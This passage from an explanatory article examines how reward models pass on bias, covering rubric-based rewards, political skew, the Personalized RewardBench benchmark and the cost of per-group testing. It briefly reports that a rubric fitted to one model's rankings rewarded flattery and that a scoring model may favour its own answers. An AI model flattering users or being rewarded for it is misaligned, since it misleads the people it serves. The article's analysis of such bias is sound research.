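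They also added gender stereotypes to the preference labels to test whether the rubric resists biased data. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained model, but the rubric passed on very little. This protection probably wouldn't extend to politics. The rubric's item on discrimination records whether the model treats men and women differently, but not which sex benefits. Its political items do record a direction, so training on muted conservative choices could lower the weight the rubric gives to conservative argument.

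The developer would at least be able to see that weight. The rubric fitted to one model's rankings rewarded flattery, contrary to the principles it came from, and the researchers could reverse the weight. A low political weight is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either what users want or what the generator suppressed. Only choices by real users can show which. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a model must score dozens of behaviours for each answer, and the scoring model may have its own lean.

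### Testing on real users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with 2,830 questions from different users. Each question has one answer that meets the user's stated needs and one written to ignore them. On meeting those needs, human raters scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on average and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

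The best reward model reached 75.9% in its strongest subject area. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but their accuracy recovered when another model first turned the history into a list of likely needs. PAL scored close to 50%, but the test has only one question per user, which leaves PAL little to learn from.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the answers and also scored highest, so some of its lead may come from recognising its own work. Raters checked the answers against written criteria instead of having users choose between them, so a softened conservative answer could pass if the criteria didn't mention how strongly the user felt. The benchmark also doesn't report results by political group.

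To detect political skew, a developer needs to set aside choices by real conservatives, liberals and religious traditionalists for testing, and report each group's results separately. With about 1,000 independent choices from a group, the developer could measure a reward model's accuracy for that group to within three percentage points. At Lambert's prices, that would cost at least $1,000 to $10,000 per group, and more for groups hard to recruit.
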